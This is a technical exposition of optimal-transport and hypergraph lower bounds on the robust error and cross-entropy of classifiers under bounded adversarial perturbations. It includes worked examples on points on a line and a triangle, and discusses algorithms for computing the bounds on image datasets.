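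Conversely, an optimal pair of potentials can be used to build a classifier. Because the cost takes only the values 0 and 1, some optimal pair also takes only those values. The classifier assigns "class 1" to every point that the adversary can reach from an input with $u=0$, and "class 2" to everything else. No input with $v=1$ conflicts with an input with $u=0$, so every point that the adversary can reach from an input with $v=1$ is labelled "class 2". The classifier is therefore correct under attack on all class 1 inputs with $u=0$ and all class 2 inputs with $v=1$, and its robust error is at most $\tfrac12(1-C_\varepsilon(P,Q))$.

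### Eight inputs on a line

For a finite set of inputs, the theorem is essentially a classical result about graphs. Suppose class A has inputs at 0, 2, 4 and 6, class B has inputs at 1, 3, 5 and 10, and the adversary's budget is 0.6. Inputs of different classes conflict if they are at most 1.2 apart, so there are six conflicting pairs: (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 6).

A single error can resolve several conflicts, so six conflicts do not imply six errors. A matching is a set of conflicting pairs in which no input appears twice. The pairs (0, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5) form a matching of size three. No matching is larger, since the input at 10 has no conflicts and class B has only three other inputs. An optimal coupling therefore matches three quarters of class A at cost 0, using these pairs. It pairs the remaining input, 6, with 10 at cost 1. The transport cost is 1/4 and the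 optimal robust error is $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac14)=\tfrac38$, so every classifier gets at least three of the eight inputs wrong under attack.

The classifier's errors must include at least one input from every conflicting pair, so they form what graph theorists call a vertex cover. Conversely, for any vertex cover, some classifier is correct under attack on every input outside it. The minimum number of errors is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover. In a graph with two sides, this equals the size of the largest matching, by the König–Egerváry theorem. Here the smallest cover is {1, 3, 5}. A classifier that labels inputs below 7 "A" and those above 7 "B" gets only those three inputs wrong.

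A computer can find the largest matching by improving a smaller one. Suppose it first pairs 2 with 1 and 4 with 5. It can't add another pair, because 3 conflicts only with 2 and 4, which are both taken. But a chain of conflicts connects the unpaired input at 0, through 1 and 2, to the unpaired input at 3. Replacing the pair (2, 1) with (0, 1) and (2, 3) therefore adds one pair. When no such chain remains, the matching is as large as possible.

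The same search finds the optimal classifier by following chains from the unpaired A input at 6. That input conflicts with 5, whose partner is 4; 4 conflicts with 3, whose partner is 2; and 2 conflicts with 1, whose partner is 0. The optimal classifier protects all the A inputs on these chains and leaves the B inputs on them unprotected. Bhagoji and colleagues use the same chains in their general proof, with an optimal coupling in place of the matching. No chain can join two inputs paired at a cost of 1, because that would allow a lower-cost coupling.

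In this example, a classifier can also have zero clean error by answering "B" only within 0.4 of the inputs at 1, 3 and 5, and everywhere above 7. But the adversary can still push those three inputs into regions labeled "A", so the robust error is again 3/8.

### Computing the bound for a dataset

Bhagoji and colleagues apply the same reasoning to collections of images:

1. Take $k$ images from each class and compute all $k^2$ distances between images of different classes. With the 2,000 images per class that they used, this is four million distances.
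2. Replace each distance by 0 if it is at most 2ε and by 1 otherwise.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. This is the assignment problem, and standard software solves it.
4. Divide the total by $k$ to get the transport cost, and put it into the formula.

The computation doesn't use a classifier, and trying another budget only requires repeating the last three steps. The result is exact for a population consisting of just those images, so no classifier can achieve a lower error on them, even one that has memorized them all.

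*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives a version for classes of different sizes and for examples with unequal weights. A linear program assigns weight to each conflicting pair so that as little weight as possible is left over. For two samples of $n$ points each, the running time grows as $n^{1.5}$ times the average number of conflicts per point.

Estimating the transport cost of the underlying distributions is much harder, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the inputs. Dohmatob takes this result from Harel and Mannor, who had already studied the same quantity in 2015 under the name "perturbed variation".

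### A shorter proof by growing and shrinking regions

Pydi and Jog found the same formula in 2019 and proved it without constructing chains. They begin with Strassen's theorem, which rewrites the transport cost as

$$C_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\sup_{A}\big\{P(A)-Q(A^{2\varepsilon})\big\},$$

where $A$ ranges over closed sets and $A^{2\varepsilon}$ contains all points within 2ε of $A$. One direction is easy to see. A class 1 input in $A$ can have a free partner only in $A^{2\varepsilon}$, so if $A$ holds more of class 1 than $A^{2\varepsilon}$ holds of class 2, the excess must pay.

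Let $A$ be the region where a classifier predicts "class 1". A class 1 input is safe if its whole ε-neighbourhood lies in $A$, and $A^{-\varepsilon}$ is the set of such points. A class 2 input is vulnerable if it lies in $A^{\varepsilon}$, the set of points within ε of $A$. One minus twice the robust error is therefore $P(A^{-\varepsilon})-Q(A^{\varepsilon})$, and it remains to show that the best value of this expression equals the best value in Strassen's formula.

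- Starting from a classifier's region $A$, put the smaller set $A^{-\varepsilon}$ into Strassen's formula. Expanding it by ε stays inside $A$, and expanding it by another ε stays inside $A^{\varepsilon}$. Strassen's expression is therefore at least as large as the classifier's.
- Starting from a set $A$ in Strassen's formula, let the classifier answer "class 1" on $A^{\varepsilon}$. All of $A$ is then safe, and the vulnerable inputs of class 2 lie in $A^{2\varepsilon}$. The classifier's expression is at least as large as Strassen's.

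The argument also shows how to build a good classifier by choosing which class 1 inputs are worth protecting and predicting class 1 within ε of them. Pydi and Jog allow only closed regions, but this restriction does not raise the optimal robust error.

### How far apart two classes must be

Dohmatob wrongly describes the transport cost as a distance between distributions, since it violates the triangle inequality. Pydi and Jog consider three distributions, each concentrated at one of the points 0, 2ε and 4ε. The transport cost is zero between neighbouring distributions but 1 between the outer two.

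A true distance, the infinity-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty(P,Q)$, determines when the adversary can make guessing optimal. It is the smallest δ for which some coupling never pairs points more than δ apart. Pydi and Jog prove that the transport cost is zero, and hence the optimal robust error is one half, exactly when $W_\infty(P,Q)\le2\varepsilon$. For distributions with densities on a line, this condition means that corresponding quantiles never differ by more than 2ε. In the example with eight inputs, the pair at 6 and 10 makes $W_\infty$ equal to 4, so the adversary needs a budget of 2 to make guessing optimal.

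Average distances give a weaker bound. If $W_p$ is the $p$-th root of the lowest average $p$-th power of the distance between partners, then

$$R_\varepsilon^*\ge\tfrac12\left[1-\left(\frac{W_p(P,Q)}{2\varepsilon}\right)^p\right].$$

This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how many pairs can be more than 2ε apart when the average is small. The bound can be very loose because a few distant pairs can raise the average. For the eight inputs, $W_1$ is 1.75, and at a budget of 0.6 the formula gives a negative number, but the true value is 3/8.

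For one-dimensional distributions, Pydi and Jog found several exact solutions by guessing a coupling and a classifier together. Any coupling gives an upper limit on the transport cost and any classifier gives a lower limit, so if the two limits agree, both guesses are optimal. In one case, the classes are normal distributions centred at 0 with different standard deviations. The best classifier assigns everything farther than $m$ from 0 to the wider class, with $m$ chosen so that the wider density at $m+\varepsilon$ equals the narrower density at $m-\varepsilon$. The matching coupling pairs points near 0 with themselves and pairs the tails of the narrower class with points of the wider class that lie $2\varepsilon$ farther out.

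With standard deviations of 2 and 1, the best cut-off without an adversary is 1.36, and the error is 34 percent. At a budget of 0.5, the best cut-off moves out to 2.35, and the optimal robust error is 45.5 percent. Keeping the old cut-off would give a robust error of 52 percent, which is worse than always giving the same answer. The best boundary can therefore depend heavily on the budget. For two equally common one-dimensional normal distributions with the same variance, however, it does not move until guessing becomes optimal.

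Classes are rarely equally common in practice. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog extended Strassen's theorem to pairs of distributions with unequal total mass, which gives the optimal robust error for any class proportions as an unbalanced transport cost. The finite case shows why this works, because the König–Egerváry theorem does not require equal numbers on the two sides. If the input at 10 is removed from the example, the largest matching still has three pairs, so the best classifier makes three errors on the seven remaining inputs.

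### When the optimal classifier exists

The argument so far requires the robust error of every region to be well defined. Pydi and Jog show that this can fail when probabilities are defined only on Borel sets, as is usual, because the set of points within ε of a Borel set may not be Borel. They resolve this by extending the probabilities to a larger collection of sets that contains all these expansions. In Euclidean space, the robust error is well defined for every Lebesgue measurable region, because the ambiguous points at the edge of an expansion have zero volume.

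They also compared several models of the adversary, which could pick the worst point in each neighbourhood, apply a fixed function to all inputs of a class, alter inputs at random, or replace each class distribution by another within infinity-Wasserstein distance ε. For a classifier with a Borel region and two labels, all of these give the same robust error. An adversary whose *average* displacement is limited is stronger, since it can move some inputs further by moving others less. Every lower bound in this section therefore also holds for that adversary. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) trains networks against a related adversary, which is penalized for the distance it moves the data.

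Even a well-defined robust error might have no minimum. A sequence of increasingly intricate classifiers could approach the optimal value without any classifier attaining it. Without an adversary, a minimum always exists, because the best classifier picks the more probable label at each point. An adversary makes the label at one point affect the robust error for all nearby inputs, so the points can't be optimized one at a time.

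Part of the theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues is that some classifier attains the optimum. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) proves that such a classifier exists without using transport, for Euclidean space and any norm, when at least one class has a density. The proof takes a sequence of classifiers whose robust errors approach the optimum, extracts a subsequence whose expanded regions converge, and shows that a limit of the regions does at least as well. The density matters because the expanded regions converge everywhere except on a set of zero volume. The conference version omitted this assumption, and the extended version also corrects two other errors.

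Awasthi and colleagues also show that an optimal classifier can avoid thin features in one of its two regions, so that every point of that region lies in some ball of radius ε entirely inside the region. Relabeling the parts of a region that no such ball covers does not increase the robust error, but it can raise the clean error. In the example with eight inputs, the classifier with zero clean error has islands of width 0.8 around 1, 3 and 5, which are too narrow to hold a ball of radius 0.6. Removing them leaves the robust error at 3/8 and raises the clean error from zero to 3/8.

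Pydi and Jog also treat classification under attack as a game. The adversary chooses a shifted version of each class, with no input moving more than ε, and the classifier chooses a region. Pydi and Jog prove that this game has a pure Nash equilibrium in Euclidean space, meaning a region and a pair of shifted classes where neither player gains by changing its choice alone. The order of play therefore doesn't matter, and the optimal robust error equals the largest Bayes error the adversary can create by shifting the classes.

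The result extends to other complete, separable spaces in which any two points have a midpoint. Without midpoints, the rule that inputs conflict when they are at most 2ε apart can fail. For example, if pixel values must be whole numbers and the budget is half a unit, two images that differ by one unit in one pixel satisfy the rule, but the adversary cannot alter either image. Defining conflict as the intersection of the inputs' neighbourhoods still gives the right answer.

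At an equilibrium, the classifier and the attack constrain each other. In the matching picture, an optimal classifier gets exactly one input of every matched pair wrong and every unmatched input right. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) derives the corresponding conditions for continuous data and uses them to study when the optimal classifier is unique. Often it is not unique. For example, with classes at 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.4, any cut-off strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 is optimal. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) uses the equality between the two orders of play to establish when minimizing a smooth substitute for the robust error also minimizes the robust error.

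### General attacks and simpler bounds

Dohmatob describes an attack by listing the pairs $(x,x')$ for which the adversary may replace $x$ with $x'$. This covers attacks that no distance describes, such as erasing pixels, as do the neighbourhoods of Bhagoji and colleagues. The transport cost is 0 for pairs on the list and 1 for all others. If $C$ is the resulting transport cost between the two classes, the optimal robust error is at least $(1-C)/2$.

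For an attack with budget ε, however, the list contains only pairs at most ε apart. The transport cost therefore misses pairs that are farther apart but can both be moved to the same point between them, so the bound is valid but looser than necessary. The points at 0 and 1 are a counterexample to Dohmatob's claim that the bound becomes an equality for distances with midpoints. At a budget of 0.6, his formula gives zero, while the optimal robust error is one half. The table compares the bounds for the eight inputs on a line.

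| Budget ε | Optimal robust error | Bound counting conflicts up to ε | Bound from average distance $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 39.1% |

Dohmatob also expresses the transport cost in terms of altered data. With the budget corrected, the transport cost equals the smallest total variation distance between the two classes that the adversary can achieve by moving each input by at most ε. He concludes from this that practitioners should train normally on data altered by an optimal attack instead of using adversarial training, which keeps generating new attacks against the current network.

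That advice does not follow from the formula. With classes at 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.4, no attack can make the classes overlap, so leaving every input alone is optimal for the adversary. Normal training on the unaltered data might put the cut-off at 0.2. The classifier would make no training errors, but an adversary could move every input at 0 to 0.4 and raise the error to one half, when the lowest possible robust error is zero. The classifier in an equilibrium is robust, but many others do equally well against the equilibrium attack and fail against a different one.

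A simple way to get an explicit bound is to shift each class as a whole. If the adversary adds a vector $z$ of length at most ε to every input of class 1 and subtracts it from every input of class 2, then

$$R_\varepsilon^*\ge\tfrac12\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P+z,\,Q-z)\big),$$

where TV is the total variation distance and $P+z$ is the distribution of class 1 after the shift. Dohmatob connects bounds of this type with universal perturbations, single vectors that fool a network on many images at once. For two classes with the same shape, the bound reaches one half as soon as ε is half the distance between their centres. When both are Gaussian with the same covariance, Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best shift is an optimal attack at every budget.

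Dohmatob's bound for light-tailed classes uses less information. Suppose that in each class at most a share $\alpha(t)$ of inputs lies farther than $t$ from the centre, and that the centres are a distance $D$ apart. By the triangle inequality, two inputs conflict whenever each is within $\varepsilon-D/2$ of its own centre, which gives

$$R_\varepsilon^*\ge\tfrac12-\alpha(\varepsilon-D/2)$$

after correcting for the meeting point halfway. Dohmatob applies his version to Gaussian classes under an L-infinity attack and calls the result a manifestation of concentration in high dimensions. But his estimate of the tail is $\alpha(t)=2n\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, which increases with the dimension $n$, so the bound gets weaker as the dimension grows. In 3,072 dimensions it becomes positive only when the budget exceeds $D/2$ by about 4.3σ. Shifting the two classes onto each other already shows that the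 error is one half at a budget of $D/2$.

### How the transport floor differs from a concentration bound

Bhagoji and colleagues point out two advantages of the transport formula over the results of Mahloujifar and colleagues and of Dohmatob's earlier paper. It gives the robust error of the best classifier directly, even when that classifier has no clean error. It also holds at every budget, while the concentration bounds are uninformative until the budget exceeds a critical value. Because the formula is an equality, it cannot be tightened. But it requires both class distributions, or at least samples from them, while a concentration bound requires only a property such as roundness or independent coordinates.

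In the two concentric spheres example of Gilmer and colleagues, inputs of different classes are never closer than 0.3, so at any budget below 0.15 no pairs conflict and the optimal robust error is zero. At 0.15, every inner point conflicts with the outer point in the same direction. Pairing them gives a transport cost of zero, so the optimal robust error jumps to one half. This calculation does not depend on the dimension, although the dimension determines how close an imperfect classifier's mistakes must lie to a typical input.

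## Transport bounds for many classes and for other losses

With two classes, the adversary can confuse inputs only in pairs, so the transport formula is exact. With three or more, the adversary may be able to move inputs from several classes to the same point, and knowing which pairs of inputs conflict is not enough to determine whether such a point exists.

If three inputs from different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, an adversary with a Euclidean budget of ε = 0.5 can move any two of them to the midpoint of the side between them. Moving all three to the same point requires ε to be at least about 0.577, the distance from a corner to the centre. At ε = 0.55, every pair therefore conflicts, but the three inputs do not conflict jointly.

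### The conflict hypergraph

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, represent joint conflicts with a hypergraph, a graph whose edges may join more than two points. Its vertices are the inputs with positive probability. A set of inputs forms a hyperedge if they each belong to a different class and their neighbourhoods share a point. Each input on its own is therefore a hyperedge, and so is every non-empty subset of a hyperedge.

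Their classifiers are soft, meaning they give each label a probability instead of choosing one label. The adversary knows these probabilities but not which label a random draw will produce. The robust error of a soft classifier is the average probability of a wrong label after the most harmful allowed change. Let $q_v$ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of input $v$ anywhere in the neighbourhood of $v$. The inputs in a hyperedge can all reach some common point, where the classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the values $q_v$ for those inputs add up to at most 1.

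There is no other restriction on the $q_v$. Given any non-negative numbers that satisfy these inequalities, a suitable classifier gives each label, at each point, the largest $q_v$ among the inputs of that class that can reach the point. The inputs with these largest values share the point, so they form a hyperedge and the probabilities add up to at most 1. Any remainder can go to an arbitrary label. If $p_v$ is the probability of input $v$, the lowest robust error of any soft classifier, $R^{\text{soft}}_\varepsilon$, is the solution of a linear program:

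$$1-R^{\text{soft}}_\varepsilon=\max_{q\ge 0}\ \sum_v p_v q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le 1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

The dual program describes the adversary. It assigns each hyperedge a weight $z_e\ge0$ and minimizes the total weight, subject to the weights of the hyperedges containing $v$ adding up to $p_v$. The adversary moves an amount $z_e$ of probability from each input in $e$ to their common point. Every class in the hyperedge contributes equally there, so any classifier gets at most $z_e$ of that probability right. By linear-programming duality, the best attack and the best classifier give the same value.

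### When randomization helps

Let the three inputs $u$, $v$ and $w$ at the corners of the triangle be equally likely. At ε = 0.55, the constraints are $q_u+q_v\le1$, $q_v+q_w\le1$ and $q_u+q_w\le1$. Adding them gives $q_u+q_v+q_w\le\tfrac32$, so no soft classifier is right more than half the time. A classifier reaches this limit if it splits its probability equally between two labels wherever two neighbourhoods overlap. The best attack moves each input to one of that input's two overlaps, each with probability $\tfrac12$.

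For a deterministic classifier, each $q$ is 0 or 1 and no two can both be 1, so it can protect only one input and its robust error is at least 2/3. Always giving the same label achieves this bound. Another rule gives $u$'s label where $u$ and $v$ overlap, $v$'s label where $v$ and $w$ overlap, and $w$'s label where $w$ and $u$ overlap. This rule is right half the time against the coin-tossing attack, but an adversary who knows the rule can move every input into the overlap where it gets the wrong label, which raises the error to 100 percent. With two classes the order of play made no difference, but here a deterministic classifier does worse if the adversary moves second.

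At ε = 0.6 all three neighbourhoods share a point, so $q_u+q_v+q_w\le1$. The robust error is then at least 2/3 for both soft and deterministic classifiers, and randomization does not reduce it.

If the inputs are not equally likely, the best soft classifier is correct with probability $\max(p_u,p_v,p_w,\tfrac12)$ when only pairs conflict and $\max(p_u,p_v,p_w)$ when all three conflict jointly. These expressions are probabilities of correct classification, although Dai and colleagues print them as errors. Randomization therefore helps only when the inputs conflict in pairs but not jointly and each has probability below $\tfrac12$.

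The gain from randomization can be much larger with more classes. Ten inputs from ten classes can all lie at distance 1 from one another in nine dimensions. At ε = 0.55, every pair conflicts but no three do, so the best soft classifier errs half of the time and the best deterministic one errs 90 percent of the time. This example depends on the norm. L-infinity neighbourhoods are boxes with parallel sides, and if every two of them overlap, they all share a common point. Randomization can still help under that norm. If five inputs form a ring and each conflicts only with its two neighbours, the lowest possible error is 1/2 for a soft classifier and 3/5 for a deterministic one.

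These examples all contain a ring with an odd number of conflicts. With two classes, such a ring is impossible because the classes must alternate around it, so randomization never helps.

Finding the best deterministic classifier is also much harder with many classes. It requires finding the most probable set of inputs in which no two conflict. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Dai and colleagues bound the best classifier's error from above using a random procedure based on the Caro–Wei theorem from graph theory. The procedure draws inputs one at a time and protects each input drawn before all the inputs that conflict with it. No two protected inputs conflict, so some deterministic classifier is right on all of them under attack. For the triangle, the procedure always protects exactly one input, so the bound equals the true minimum error of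 2/3. On standard image datasets with small budgets, this upper bound is close to the lower bound for soft classifiers, so randomization could reduce the error only slightly.

Dai and colleagues also drew 1,000 points from each of three round Gaussian classes in the plane, with centres at distance 3 from the origin. When the classes were tightly clustered, a deterministic classifier that divides the plane into three sectors matched the soft optimum up to a budget of about 2.5. If the centres are evenly spaced around the origin, they are 5.2 apart, so pairs of them begin to conflict at a budget of 2.6 and all three conflict jointly only at 3. So the sectors stop being optimal at about the budget where the classes start to behave like the corners of the triangle.

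### Barycenters and transport between several classes

The linear program needs a finite set of inputs. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, treat general distributions and also let the adversary pay a price that depends on distance. Let $\mu_i$ be the distribution of inputs in class $i$, scaled so that its total equals the share of that class. The adversary replaces it with a shifted version $\tilde\mu_i$ at transport cost $C(\mu_i,\tilde\mu_i)$. They prove that

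$$1-R^{\text{soft}}_\varepsilon=\min_{\lambda,\tilde\mu_1,\dots,\tilde\mu_K}\Big\{\lambda(\mathcal X)+\sum_{i=1}^K C(\mu_i,\tilde\mu_i)\ :\ \lambda\ge\tilde\mu_i\ \text{for every } i\Big\},$$

where $\lambda(\mathcal X)$ is the total mass of λ. With a hard budget, $C$ is zero if no input has to move farther than ε and infinite otherwise.

For fixed shifted classes, the smallest possible λ is the pointwise maximum of the $\tilde\mu_i$. The best classifier chooses the most common class at each point, so its accuracy is the total mass of this maximum. The minimum over all shifts is therefore one minus the largest Bayes error that the adversary can create, as with two classes. The formula is a generalized barycenter problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycenter is a kind of average of several distributions, chosen to minimize the total transport cost to them. In the generalized version, each shifted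 class only has to be at most λ at every point, and the quantity being minimized includes the total mass of λ.

Splitting λ according to which classes overlap turns the problem into transport between several distributions at once, known as multimarginal optimal transport. For every non-empty set of classes $A$, let $\pi_A$ be a distribution over groups with one input from each class in $A$. Together, the groups must use up every class exactly. The problem becomes

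$$1-R^{\text{soft}}_\varepsilon=\min_{\{\pi_A\}}\ \sum_A\int\big(1+c_A(x_A)\big)\,d\pi_A(x_A),\qquad c_A(x_A)=\inf_{x'}\sum_{i\in A}c(x',x_i).$$

Here $x_A$ is a group of inputs and $c(x',x_i)$ is the penalty for moving $x_i$ to $x'$. With a hard budget, $c_A$ is zero if the inputs in the group conflict jointly and infinite otherwise, so for finite data the problem is again the adversary's linear program. Each group adds 1 to the objective whether it contains one input or ten, which favours large groups.

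Standard multimarginal transport uses a single joint distribution over tuples of fixed length. García Trillos and colleagues fit the problem into that form by adding an artificial "ghost" point, which fills the empty places in groups with fewer than $K$ inputs, where $K$ is the number of classes. The formulation also implies that an optimal attack never needs to combine more than $K$ inputs at one point, even if the data are continuous.

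The adversary sometimes does better with smaller groups than with the largest one. Suppose that six inputs are equally likely. Three of them, $a$, $b$ and $c$, conflict jointly, and each of the three also conflicts with its own outer input, which has no other conflicts. If the adversary moves $a$, $b$ and $c$ to their common point, a classifier can be right on one of them and on all three outer inputs, or four inputs out of six. If the adversary instead pairs each of the three with its outer input, the classifier can be right on only three.

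### Leaving out the large conflicts

The number of possible hyperedges grows exponentially with the number of classes. Ten classes with 100 inputs each allow about $10^{20}$ hyperedges, but only 450,000 are pairs and 120 million are triples. Researchers therefore truncate the problem by keeping only hyperedges with at most $m$ inputs.

Truncation removes constraints, which can only raise the highest attainable accuracy, so the lower bound on robust error remains valid but may be weaker. For the triangle at ε = 0.6, keeping only pairs gives a bound of 1/2, although the optimal robust error is 2/3. The choice $q_v=1/m$ satisfies every remaining constraint, so a truncated bound can never exceed $1-1/m$. With pairs alone, the bound for a ten-class problem is at most 50 percent, even when every input conflicts with every other and the true value is 90 percent.

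Dai and colleagues interpret the truncated program as a game in which the adversary, after altering an input, must also give the classifier a list of $m$ labels that includes the correct one. When all three neighbourhoods of the triangle share a point, a list of two labels rules out one candidate, and the classifier is right half of the time.

A bound that takes even less computation comes from solving the problem separately for each pair of classes and combining the results. In the corresponding game, the adversary must choose the two labels on the list before it sees the input, so it can't steer sevens that look like ones towards class 1 and sevens that look like nines towards class 9. Dai and colleagues found this bound much looser than the one from a truncated hypergraph.

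García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, calculate how much truncation can lose. If an optimal attack puts a total weight $w_k$ on groups of size $k$, keeping only groups of at most $m$ inputs lowers the bound by no more than

$$\sum_{k>m}\Big(\frac km-1\Big)w_k.$$

The proof replaces each group of size $k$ with equal amounts of all its subsets of size $m$, which multiplies the weight by $k/m$. For the triangle with a joint conflict, $w_3=\tfrac13$ and $m=2$, so the possible loss is 1/6, which equals the gap between 2/3 and 1/2.

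Joint conflicts can be numerous without affecting the bound. On CIFAR-10 photographs at an L2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million triples and 10 million quadruples, but adding them to the pairs did not change the bound. A triple matters only if the pairwise solution gives its three inputs values that sum to more than 1, as three values of 1/2 do. If one of the three has the value 1, the pairwise constraints already force the others to 0. In their experiments on handwritten digits and photographs, triples began to matter only at larger budgets, where many inputs received values near 1/2.

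### Computing the bounds

The first task is to find the conflicts. Every part of a joint conflict must itself be a conflict, so García Trillos and colleagues build large groups from smaller ones. They merge two groups of size $k-1$ that share all but one input each, then test whether the combined inputs can reach a common point. With L-infinity distance, this only requires intersecting boxes. With Euclidean distance, the inputs conflict if the smallest ball that contains them has a radius of at most ε. Dai and colleagues calculate that radius from the distances between the inputs, without using their thousands of coordinates. If $D$ is the matrix of squared distances, the sphere through all the inputs has radius $r$ with

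$$r^2=\frac{1}{2\,\mathbf 1^{\top}D^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

This is the smallest ball when its centre lies in the convex hull of the inputs. This holds for the equilateral triangle, and the formula gives $r^2=1/3$. In an obtuse triangle, the longest side alone determines the smallest ball.

General-purpose software can then solve the linear program. Dai and colleagues ran the computation on ten processors for the full CIFAR-10 training set at an L2 budget of 4. It took 188 seconds with only pairs and 10,414 seconds, almost three hours, with triples added. With quadruples, it did not finish within a day.

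Entropic methods replace the linear program with repeated rescaling. General multimarginal algorithms of this kind can become too expensive beyond four classes, as García Trillos and colleagues warned in 2022. The 2024 paper adapts the Sinkhorn algorithm to the truncated problem by adding a small reward, of strength η, for spreading weight over many groups. The optimal weight of a conflicting group $e$ then has the form

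$$z_e=\exp\Big(\frac{\sum_{v\in e}g_v-1}{\eta}\Big),$$

so the algorithm has to find only one number $g_v$ per input. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start with every $g_v$ equal to zero.
2. Find the class whose inputs have total weights farthest from their required probabilities.
3. Adjust the $g_v$ of that class so that its weights become exactly right. This disturbs the other classes.
4. Repeat until the remaining discrepancy is small enough.
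5. Scale down any input that has too much weight, and make up any shortfall by leaving part of the input's probability where it is.

After the last step, the weights describe an attack that the adversary could carry out, so even a rough solution gives a valid lower bound. García Trillos and colleagues say that skipping this step barely changes the value, but the value is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

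Their limit on the number of operations is proportional to

$$\frac{m^2K^2N\log(Kn)}{\delta^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of conflicting groups, $n$ the number of inputs per class and δ the permitted error. Halving δ therefore quadruples the limit. Truncation helps because $N$ grows at worst like $n^m$ instead of $n^K$. They tested the method on 100 images from each of ten classes, from MNIST and from CIFAR-10. Bounds from pairs and from triples were nearly identical as long as they stayed below 0.3.

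Genetic column generation solves the linear program using only a small part of it at a time. García Trillos and García Trillos cite Penka's 2025 application of the method to adversarial classification. The general method solves the program for a small collection of groups, then forms new groups by changing one member of a group that already carries weight. A new group is worth adding if the current values $q_v$ of its members sum to more than 1. For the triangle with a joint conflict, a collection of pairs gives three values of 1/2, which sum to 3/2, so the triple is worth adding and raises the bound from 1/2 to 2/3. The adversary can carry out the attack found at every stage, so the bound is valid even if the search stops early. The search can reach large groups without listing them all, but random proposals may miss a useful one.

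These values also depend on which inputs are in the sample. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove central limit theorems that describe the random variation of the optimal robust error computed from a sample around its average. The theorems require the optimal potentials to be unique, which Kim and Kwon prove only for two classes. Their argument also relies on a sufficiently regular cost function, and a hard budget can make the optimum jump. In their example, the neighbourhoods of three equally likely inputs just touch at one point. If one input moves away even slightly, only the other two still conflict, and the optimal robust error drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

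### Cross-entropy with two classes

Neural networks usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the average of $-\log h(x)_y$, where $h(x)_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$. A bound on robust error does not show how low this training loss can go under attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, solved the problem for two classes. The conflicts restrict the values $q_v$ in the same way as before, and only the objective changes:

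$$\min_{q}\ -\sum_v p_v\log q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_v\le1,\quad q_u+q_v\le1\ \text{ for every conflicting pair}.$$

The minimum is the graph entropy of the conflict graph, a quantity that János Körner introduced in 1973 for a coding problem.

Their algorithm starts by guessing that all inputs of a class should have the same $q$, equal to that class's share of the data. A linear program either confirms the guess or divides the inputs into two groups, and the algorithm then treats each group separately. In the earlier example with eight inputs on a line and a budget of 0.6, the initial guess is 1/2 for everything. The linear program rejects it and separates the input at 10, which has no conflicts and gets the value 1. The remaining group has four inputs of class A and three of class B, so the next guess is 4/7 and 3/7, which turns out to be optimal. The lowest possible cross-entropy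 under attack is

$$-\tfrac18\big(4\log\tfrac47+3\log\tfrac37\big)\approx0.60.$$

The classifier that minimized robust error in this example misclassifies the inputs at 1, 3 and 5 under attack. If it gives their correct labels zero probability, its cross-entropy under attack is infinite. The classifier that minimizes cross-entropy gives every correct label a nonzero probability. If it always outputs the more probable label, it also reaches the optimal robust error of 3/8.

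Bhagoji and colleagues report that the algorithm takes tens of seconds on two-class problems from MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, which is several orders of magnitude faster than a general convex solver. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance and opposite means, they show that the attack that maximizes the error also maximizes the cross-entropy.

### General losses with many classes

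García Trillos and García Trillos extended the result in 2025 to any number of classes and to convex losses in general. For cross-entropy and a hard budget, the program is

$$\min_{\psi_1,\dots,\psi_K}\ -\sum_{i=1}^K\int\log\psi_i(x)\,d\mu_i(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in A}\psi_i(x_i)\le1$$

for every set of classes $A$ and every group of inputs $x_i$, one from each class in $A$, whose neighbourhoods share a point. For finite data, $\psi_i(x)$ is simply $q_v$, so the constraints are those of the conflict hypergraph.

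In the triangle with equally likely inputs, cross-entropy is lowest when all three inputs have equal values, because the logarithm is concave. If only pairs conflict, the best value is 1/2, and the lowest cross-entropy is log 2, about 0.69. If all three conflict jointly, the best value is 1/3, and the lowest cross-entropy is log 3, about 1.10, but keeping only the pairwise constraints would still give log 2. More generally, a program truncated at groups of $m$ inputs can never give a bound above log $m$.

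The barycenter form changes as well. The requirement that λ be at least as large as every shifted class gives way to a penalty based on relative entropy:

$$1-\inf_{\lambda,\tilde\mu_1,\dots,\tilde\mu_K}\Big\{\lambda(\mathcal X)+\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\mu_i\,|\,\lambda)+\sum_iC(\mu_i,\tilde\mu_i)\Big\}.$$

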